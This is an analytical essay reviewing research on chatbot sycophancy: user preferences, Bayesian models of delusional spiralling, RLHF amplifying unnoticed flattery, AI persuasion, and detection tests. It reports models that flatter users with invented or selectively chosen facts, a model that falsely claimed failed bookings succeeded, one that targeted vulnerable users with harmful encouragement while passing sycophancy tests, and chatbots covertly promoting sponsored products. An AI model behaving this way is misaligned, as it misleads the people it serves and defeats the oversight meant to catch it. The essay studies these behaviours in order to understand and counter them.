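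Users can limit flattery by leaving only if they prefer something else when they try it. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested this with politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, whose three experiments Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their view, or one that questioned it, or they talked about cats and dogs instead. The second, with 1,019 people, repeated this for abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, compared chatbots that offered facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

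Participants consistently preferred the agreeing chatbots to the disagreeing ones, and chose them when they could. They also thought the agreeing chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. This is a serious problem for the idea that users will leave a flatterer once they become suspicious. A supporter of gun control who worries about bias may try two chatbots, find that one keeps raising objections, and settle on the flatterer because it seems fairer.

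The third experiment also found that people enjoyed the conversation more because the chatbot validated them, but that their views became more extreme and more certain because it gave them one-sided facts. Removing only the validation would therefore leave most of the chatbot's effect on their views.

People show a similar preference when they discuss quarrels and romantic relationships with a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13 per cent more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side. Braeden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem that mattered to them with a chatbot. Jason Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees") reports that people whose chatbot affirmed them found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, while those whose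 chatbot challenged them felt that they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further.

Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size. The study also measured how much people felt they had learned, which isn't the same as whether they later made better decisions. Its third group talked to an ordinary chatbot, which had nearly the same effects as the affirming one. Most people who use a chatbot without changing its settings may therefore already have the version participants liked.

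Naveed and Fain's comparison of four chatbots shows that this liking has little to do with accuracy. In an automated test, separate from the policy discussions, a simulated user argued repeatedly for wrong answers. The table compares each chatbot's share of correct final answers in that test with its ratings from people who discussed policy. Ratings are given as the advantage over the accuracy-first version, on a five-point scale.

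| Version of the chatbot | Right answers after pressure | Advantage in respectfulness | Advantage in satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly all its right answers under pressure, yet people found it about as respectful as the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap. Participants never saw the automated test, and a question such as whether plastic bags should be illegal has no correct answer, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. Without pressure to change their answers, the four versions were about equally accurate.

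The accuracy-first version's low ratings may also be due to its tone. Its instructions were to correct people directly and leave out unnecessary praise, so it differed from the other versions in tone as well as in agreement. Sun and Wang's experiment, which varied the two separately, suggests that tone matters. A chatbot that disagreed more gracefully might get ratings much closer to those of the other versions.

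Users of the accuracy-first version didn't cut their conversations short either. They averaged 3.57 exchanges per topic, compared with 3.28 for the strongly sycophantic version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were paid participants who had to complete a minimum number of exchanges, so this is weak evidence of whether they would have returned to the chatbot the next day. In the second study, 198 people got feedback on two simple emails they had written, one to a shop and one to a landlord. The accuracy-first version prompted them to add about 15 words on average, and the ordinary one about 9, but the finished emails were equally good, so the ordinary version's flattery did no measurable harm on these tasks.

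### More flattery than users want

Users don't seem to want as much flattery as possible. In Naveed and Fain's study, neither of the sycophantic versions got significantly better ratings than the ordinary chatbot. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann found a stronger sign of this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people tasks with money at stake, such as investing or forecasting share prices, and let them consult either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

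The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's first inclination, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, although that result was only weakly significant (p < 0.10). Their stated willingness is better evidence than most stated intentions, because their answers could affect which chatbot they got in a later task.

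Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's chatbots may be close to the amount of validation that users like best. This would explain why the studies seem to disagree, since users rate a chatbot lower when it agrees with them less than usual, and can also rate it lower when it agrees much more. It also fits Jones's expectation that people like a human flatterer more as the flattery increases, but only up to a point. If developers adjust their models to users' ratings, they should end up near the level users like best, and the April update may have gone past it.

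This limit is real, but it depends on users' taste. They can be satisfied with a chatbot that is 29 points more likely to mention an argument when it suits them. Dissatisfied users also have few alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. Some Reddit users did get franker answers from a rival, but a user who switches at random will probably end up with another chatbot that flatters them.

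The same comparison found no clear trend towards more sycophantic models over time, which counts against the idea that companies are competing to flatter users the most. Technical difficulty doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to reducing sycophancy. Lee describes an experiment at Georgia Tech in which eight models talked to simulated users with delusions. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced the answers that affirmed a delusion by 73.8 per cent. A company that adds such an instruction has to accept that some users will like its chatbot less.

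### Three weeks with the same chatbot

A user may need time to become suspicious, and most of these experiments lasted for only one conversation. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer study with 1,364 participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Participants in three groups each had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. A fourth group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that approval could do harm.

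The participants didn't tire of the sycophantic chatbot. They felt more understood by it than by the neutral one at the start, and the difference grew. Their ratings of their mood after the conversations stayed level or fell slightly, but remained higher than with the other two chatbots, as did their ratings of the conversations' helpfulness. They also reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

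About 84 per cent of people with a chatbot completed all twelve conversations, and the proportion didn't differ significantly between the three versions. But they earned a bonus for finishing, so people who disliked their chatbot had a reason to keep using it.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask directly about suspicion, and participants could have felt understood while also doubting the chatbot's sincerity. Participants' ratings at the end of the study did confirm that the three versions differed in how much they validated and challenged people, so they had noticed the validation in some sense, and it hadn't put them off. Dan Jurafsky, who worked on Cheng and colleagues' experiments, similarly told Stanford (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery is making them more self-centred.

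Three weeks may also be too short for participants to grow suspicious. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, and participants discussed a range of topics, so they had few chances to catch it contradicting itself. The Reddit users who grew suspicious had often used ChatGPT for work, where a bad idea eventually fails. ChatGPT's users could also compare their experiences with one another in April 2025, as they did, while participants in the study could not.

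In a separate experiment, the researchers let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. A large minority therefore rejected the sycophantic version, some of them for the reason Jones would have expected.

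### Whether the withdrawal shows a limit on flattery

The April episode can support an optimistic reading. Users noticed the flattery within days, thought less of ChatGPT for it and forced OpenAI to withdraw the update. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold a model back if it behaves badly even when users rate it well. If OpenAI keeps to this, a few days of ridicule will have led to a lasting check on its models.

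The other reading is that the public stopped only crude flattery. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and a model can be much less sycophantic than the April update and still side with its users too often. In Cheng and colleagues' sample, leading models still affirmed about half of the people whom Reddit readers had blamed, and the ordinary chatbots in Hall and Hart's experiment worked much like chatbots instructed to agree. These models caused no comparable outcry. A screenshot of a chatbot calling somebody divine is funny, but a reply that leaves out one side of a quarrel looks like ordinary advice to anyone who doesn't know that side.

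The evidence favours this second reading. In the experiments, people left a flattering chatbot or rated it lower only when it flattered them much more than usual, and they lowered their ratings at least as much when it challenged them. The limit users enforce is therefore well above the level at which flattery starts to affect their judgement. Users also had to compare many conversations publicly to enforce that limit in April, after private ratings had favoured the update.

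OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might have helped detect the flattery in the April update, because users could have tired of its praise within a month. It would be less likely to help with the chatbot in the three-week study, whose users felt better understood the longer they talked to it. The expert testers are a more promising safeguard, because they weren't asking for advice about their own lives and had a written standard to compare the answers with. They noticed something wrong before the release, even though nobody had told them what to look for.

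## A perfectly rational sceptic and a chatbot that adapts to its users

Users may fall for a chatbot's flattery because they are busy, lonely or careless with evidence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users without these weaknesses, who never make a mistake in reasoning. Some of these users also know that the chatbot may be flattering them, so they discount its agreement more consistently than any real person could.

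The researchers wanted to explain delusional spiralling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone certain of something outlandish. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. Chat transcripts show that two of the people affected, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions kept growing.

### A hundred rounds of conversation

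The simulated user doesn't know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by thinking each equally likely. In fact they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She states a view, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring if vaccines are safe, and a 2/5 chance if they are dangerous.
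3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters her by reporting a fact that supports the view she has just stated, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes's rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how many users ever became 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous.

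A naive user assumes every report is an honest, randomly chosen fact, so each one shifts her odds by a factor of 3/2 in one direction or the other. She reaches 99 per cent confidence once she has heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones. With an honest chatbot, the likelihoods imply that the chance of this is less than 1 per cent. With a chatbot that always flatters, it happened in half of the conversations. The chatbot confirms whichever view the user states first, which makes her more likely to state it again. Even a chatbot with a π of 0.1 misled significantly more naive users than an honest one did.

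The chatbot in this model is not designed to convince anyone that vaccines are dangerous. Its inventions are only part of the problem, since it misled more naive users by flattering them than a chatbot that invented facts at random, whatever the user thought.

### What agreement is worth to a sceptic

An informed user knows how the chatbot works but not how often it flatters (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises her estimate of π and her view of vaccines together.

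The calculation is simplest if she already knows that π is 0.5. Suppose she says that vaccines are safe and the chatbot agrees. If they are safe, the chance of it agreeing was 80 per cent, made up of a 50 per cent chance that it would flatter her and a 30 per cent chance that it would honestly report a reassuring fact. If they are dangerous, the second chance falls to 20 per cent and the total to 70 per cent. Its agreement multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and raises her confidence that vaccines are safe from 50 to 53 per cent. Agreement from an honest chatbot would have raised it to 60 per cent.

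The table gives the same calculation for other values of π.

| How often the chatbot flatters | Effect of one agreement on her odds | Agreements in a row needed to go from 50 to 99 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | × 1.50 | 12 |
| Half the time | × 1.14 | 35 |
| 80 per cent of the time | × 1.05 | 104 |
| Always | × 1.00 | No number is enough |

In the simulations, the flattering chatbot misled informed users far less often than naive ones. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, it still misled significantly more informed users than an honest chatbot did. The rate fell once π reached 0.6, because such frequent agreement is easy to recognise as flattery. A user who knew that π was 0.8 would not reach 99 per cent confidence even if the chatbot agreed with her in all 100 rounds.

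Probability theory also limits the damage. Someone who starts at even odds and reads all the evidence correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. This limit applies to the informed user on average across the values of π she considers possible. She can do worse at particular values, but perfectly rational suspicion removes most of the danger the naive user faces. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small risk still matters when a billion people use chatbots.

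Real users have no such guarantee, because they don't know the rules the chatbot follows and may badly underestimate π. Suppose the chatbot flatters 80 per cent of the time, and a user says in all 100 rounds that vaccines are dangerous. On average, it agrees 88 times and disagrees 12. If she knows the true rate of flattery, these replies lower her confidence in the mistaken view from 50 to 28 per cent. If she suspects flattery but thinks it happens only 20 per cent of the time, the same replies make her practically certain that she is right. The warned users in the banner experiment, whose trust fell only slightly, may also have been suspicious, but not suspicious enough.

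### Why occasional disagreement buys credibility

When the chatbot disagrees with the user who knows that π is 0.5, she multiplies the odds that her view is right by 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. An honest chatbot's disagreement would have the same effect, because this chatbot never disagrees when it is flattering her. It takes about three agreements to offset one disagreement.

Disagreement also changes what an informed user thinks of the chatbot. At the start, her average estimate of π is 0.5. If the first reply agrees with her, the estimate rises to 0.56, and a second agreement multiplies her odds by only 1.10. If the first reply disagrees, the estimate falls to 0.33, and an agreement in the next round multiplies her odds by 1.22. The disagreement weakens her belief about vaccines somewhat, but later agreement then moves her more. This helps to explain why moderate flattery did better than constant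 flattery against informed users.

In the simulation, the chatbot can disagree with the user only about the question on which it flatters her, so it must give up some flattery to gain credibility. A flatterer who can choose what to disagree about gives up less, like the employee who argues with his manager before giving in. For example, a chatbot could criticise the spelling in a business plan and then approve the flaw that will ruin the business.

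### Flattering with true facts only

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that can't invent facts. When it flatters, it picks whichever of its two true facts better suits the user. If vaccines are safe and the user says they are dangerous, it can still offer an alarming fact 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an honest chatbot. It misled fewer of the naive users than the inventing chatbot did, but more of the informed ones. It also misled significantly more informed users than an honest chatbot did at every π from 0.2 upwards.

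The informed user is right to give this chatbot's agreement more weight. At a π of 0.5, it should multiply her odds by about 1.38, rather than 1.14, because the chatbot can agree only when at least one of the facts supports her view. She presumably learns the truth more often as a result. But she also gets fewer signs of flattery, since the chatbot sometimes has no suitable fact and has to disagree.

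*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies selective evidence in theory and then with real people. In the model, a user tells a chatbot her current guess and receives examples chosen to fit it, but she takes them for a fair sample. If 60 per cent of users start with one guess and 40 per cent with another, the split is still 60 to 40 after many such examples, but everyone is much surer of their guess.

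To test this, they asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another set. Someone who guessed "goes up by 2" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the actual rule, so it can't show that the guess is too narrow.

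| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary model did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to praise people's thinking but not told which numbers to show, 11.8 per cent found the rule. The examples therefore seem to have mattered more than the compliments, which are what a suspicious person would discount.

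The participants had no warning, so they correspond to Chandra and colleagues' naive users. They also had only a few minutes and nothing at stake. Sixteen per cent of the random-number group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the group whose chatbot confirmed their guesses, so the difference in confidence is less reliable than its size suggests.

### A judge who knows that the evidence is slanted

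Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), *Bayesian Persuasion*. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to decide correctly, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can design the investigation however he likes but must report its result honestly.

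Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30 people. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that clears 40 of the 70 innocent people and implicates the other 60 defendants, half of whom are guilty. The judge knows exactly how he designed it, but anyone it implicates has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, so she convicts. She ends up convicting 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

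Her beliefs are correct throughout. They must average the 30 per cent she started with, and they do, because she puts the probability of guilt at 50 per cent for 60 defendants and at zero for the other 40. The prosecutor gains because she convicts once the probability of guilt reaches a threshold, and he brings as many cases as possible just up to it. She decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody, so the investigation neither helps nor harms her.

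How much he gains depends on the judge's threshold. If the judge convicted only at 99 per cent certainty, the best investigation would produce just over 30 convictions, almost none of them mistaken. Someone persuading a rational sceptic therefore gains most when a small change of belief is enough to change a decision. The manager, for example, may promote the employee as soon as she thinks him slightly better than his rival. A rational audience rarely crosses Chandra and colleagues' threshold of 99 per cent by mistake, so a flattering chatbot could influence many more decisions than their count of catastrophic cases suggests.

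The prosecutor plans his campaign and is bound by the result, while the simulated chatbot only reacts to what the user has just said. Being bound may matter less than it seems, because *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) identifies conditions under which a sender who can't bind himself does just as well.

### Evidence from real conversations

In all these models, the chatbot's agreement affects what the user says next. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tested for this effect in chat logs from people who had developed delusions, many of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their messages, and the users did so in 15.3 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

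The sample included only people who had already been harmed, so it can't show how often such loops start. Real users also want some answers to be true, unlike the rational user. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds the user's biases and love of flattery to a mathematical model of the loop. In this model, the user's view can settle on either of two interpretations, one of them delusional. Sycophantic feedback above a critical level strengthens whatever the user believed at the start.

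### What models learn from users' approval

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, π never changes. Developers adjust real chatbots partly in response to what users like, so flattery that works could become more common. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to earn approval from users simulated by other AI models.

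In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to act on their urges. Even when only 2 per cent of users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while replying appropriately to the other 98 per cent. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy.

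The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it had an unexpected effect in a setting where the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking system failed. Without the filter, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but filtering led it to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

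Simulated users may not react like real ones. The researchers also wrote the descriptions of the susceptible users to suggest gullibility, although the result held when they left out such hints. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) makes a related point about its own simulated audiences: real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims.

A large experiment with real people has since confirmed part of the result. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings that people from many countries had given to chatbots' answers in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the same people compared the models without knowing which was which. The trained models were half a point more sycophantic than the original on a 10-point scale, and people preferred them. Among answers of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2 points higher out of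 100.

Tailoring a model to each person's past ratings, however, added very little. People chose the tailored model's first answer in 31.8 per cent of trials, and the first answer from a model trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5 per cent. This suggests that most people reward much the same kind of flattery. The result doesn't rule out what Williams and colleagues found, because an average across 530 people could hide a few who received very different treatment.

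Kirk and colleagues also used an AI model to simulate each participant. As a group, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in the right order, but they identified the real person's favourite of four only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The targeting experiment depended on how a few unusual individuals would react, and simulated users are least reliable at predicting such reactions.

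### Penalising only the flattery that people notice

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more with mistaken users. The idealised form of this training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user have a higher average value of e^(βr) than answers that correct the user. The change is largest when the model was about equally likely to agree or correct before training, and close to zero when it nearly always did one or the other.

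The same arithmetic shows what happens if raters punish only the flattery they notice. In an invented example, a mistaken user asks a question and, before training, the model corrects him in 60 of 100 answers, flatters him obviously in 20, and flatters him in ways raters don't notice in the other 20. Training then halves the weight of obvious flattery, because raters dislike it, and doubles the weight of the unnoticed kind, because they enjoy it.

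| Kind of answer | Before training | Effect of the ratings | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects the user | 60 | × 1 | 55 |
| Flatters him obviously | 20 | × ½ | 9 |
| Flatters him unnoticed | 20 | × 2 | 36 |

Obvious flattery falls by more than half, so complaints fall too, but total flattery rises from 40 to 45 per cent. No one has to intend this, because it happens when users rate answers on what they noticed rather than on how the answers affected them. In terms of the earlier model, in which suspicion grows with flattery, users' reactions have trained the chatbot to flatter more skilfully.

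The booking experiment is the clearest demonstration, although its filter was an AI model rather than a suspicious user. The argument also assumes that raters like flattery they don't notice, rather than being indifferent to it, and that discouraging obvious flattery leaves the subtle kind alone. Either assumption may be wrong. A model might instead learn to flatter less in general, although *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It argues that agreeing with false claims, overpraising someone's work and endorsing someone's moral views may be separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the others.

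If selection for unnoticed flattery were the main influence on models, newer ones should do worse on tests that don't rely on users to notice flattery, but some have done better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on one such test, Spiral-Bench, in which models have 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who has ideas such as conspiracy theories. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on this test and pushed back more.

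### How persuasive chatbots already are

A skilled flatterer needs some of the same abilities as a skilled persuader, and chatbots are already better than people at persuasion in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two over almost 19,000 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's opinions on British policy questions by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the paper's first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

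The difference was larger when money was involved. Professional fundraisers persuaded people to give Save the Children about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus than they would have given after an unrelated chat. An AI model persuaded people to give about 21 pence more.

This superiority seems to come from volume rather than subtlety. The AI models wrote nearly 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited one model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day would not have months between conversations for the effect to fade.

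People were bad at spotting false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This weakens the hope that real users will punish a chatbot for making things up.

Concealment is a separate skill, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured it directly. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the e-books in a catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one using a search engine or a chatbot. The last column of the table shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books. Those who had noticed no bias scored zero.

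| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the promotion roughly halved detection, but it removed more than half of the chatbot's advantage over the search engine. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were therefore not fully skilled, in the sense of getting the same benefit with less suspicion. They had little need to be in this experiment, because the labels roughly doubled detection without significantly reducing sales of the sponsored books.

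Adapting to the individual doesn't seem to be what makes chatbots persuasive either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a neutral assistant that knew nothing about the participants persuaded them at least as well as any tailored version. This is consistent with the small benefit of tailoring in Kirk and colleagues' experiment.

The persuaders in these studies argued for a set position or product, whereas a flatterer supports whatever the user already thinks. The evidence shows that AI is better than skilled people at supplying reasons, but not yet that it is better at hiding a motive. Supplying reasons may be enough for flattery to work. A chatbot that can produce dozens of true points in a user's favour within minutes is much like the fact-only flatterer, which the informed user found hardest to resist.

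### Checks that don't rely on the user

A flattering answer may be impossible to recognise on its own, but comparing it with other answers can expose it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, were good or bad. They asked each question 30 times and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80 per cent of the time. They then asked again in new conversations, mentioning that the user preferred the opposite. Because the user gave no argument, a changed verdict could only be an attempt to please.

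The models reversed themselves in 5 to 56 per cent of answers, and more capable models generally did so less. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to detect these reversals from the answer alone. Given one flattering and one honest answer, the best type of program picked out the flattering one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The programs did worse on models not included in their training. The researchers had made the task hard by forbidding the models to mention the user's preference, but flattery without such cues is the kind users are likely to miss.

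This is Plutarch's test on a large scale. Better concealment doesn't defeat it, because the tester compares verdicts instead of judging sincerity. But the test misses cases where the chatbot gives the same verdict and leaves out inconvenient facts. It would also miss Williams and colleagues' targeted model if all the test users seemed independent and sensible. Testers therefore have to vary who the user appears to be as well as what she thinks, and include users who seem lonely, gullible or desperate for approval.

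Developers can go further and measure what their models do to people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests that Google published with its Gemini 3 Pro model, describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes participants' beliefs and behaviour. Such experiments can detect influence that no participant noticed, if they compare participants with similar people who talked to a different model or to none. But they help only if the developer acts on the results, even when users prefer the more manipulative model.

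Training can also target agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that keeps a model from agreeing with mistaken users more often than it did before training, but otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible. In the invented example, this would hold flattery at 40 answers in 100. But the penalty treats both kinds of flattery alike, so about 32 of the 40 would be the unnoticed kind, up from 20. It also works only if the measure of agreement can recognise the subtle answers.

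Any such remedy has to leave the model able to learn from its users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes agreement with false claims as an excessive form of a useful behaviour, changing an answer in response to what the user says. No one has yet found a way to remove the excessive agreement without weakening the useful behaviour. When a patient mentions an allergy, the chatbot's advice needs to change, so developers have to test for that as well as for flattery.
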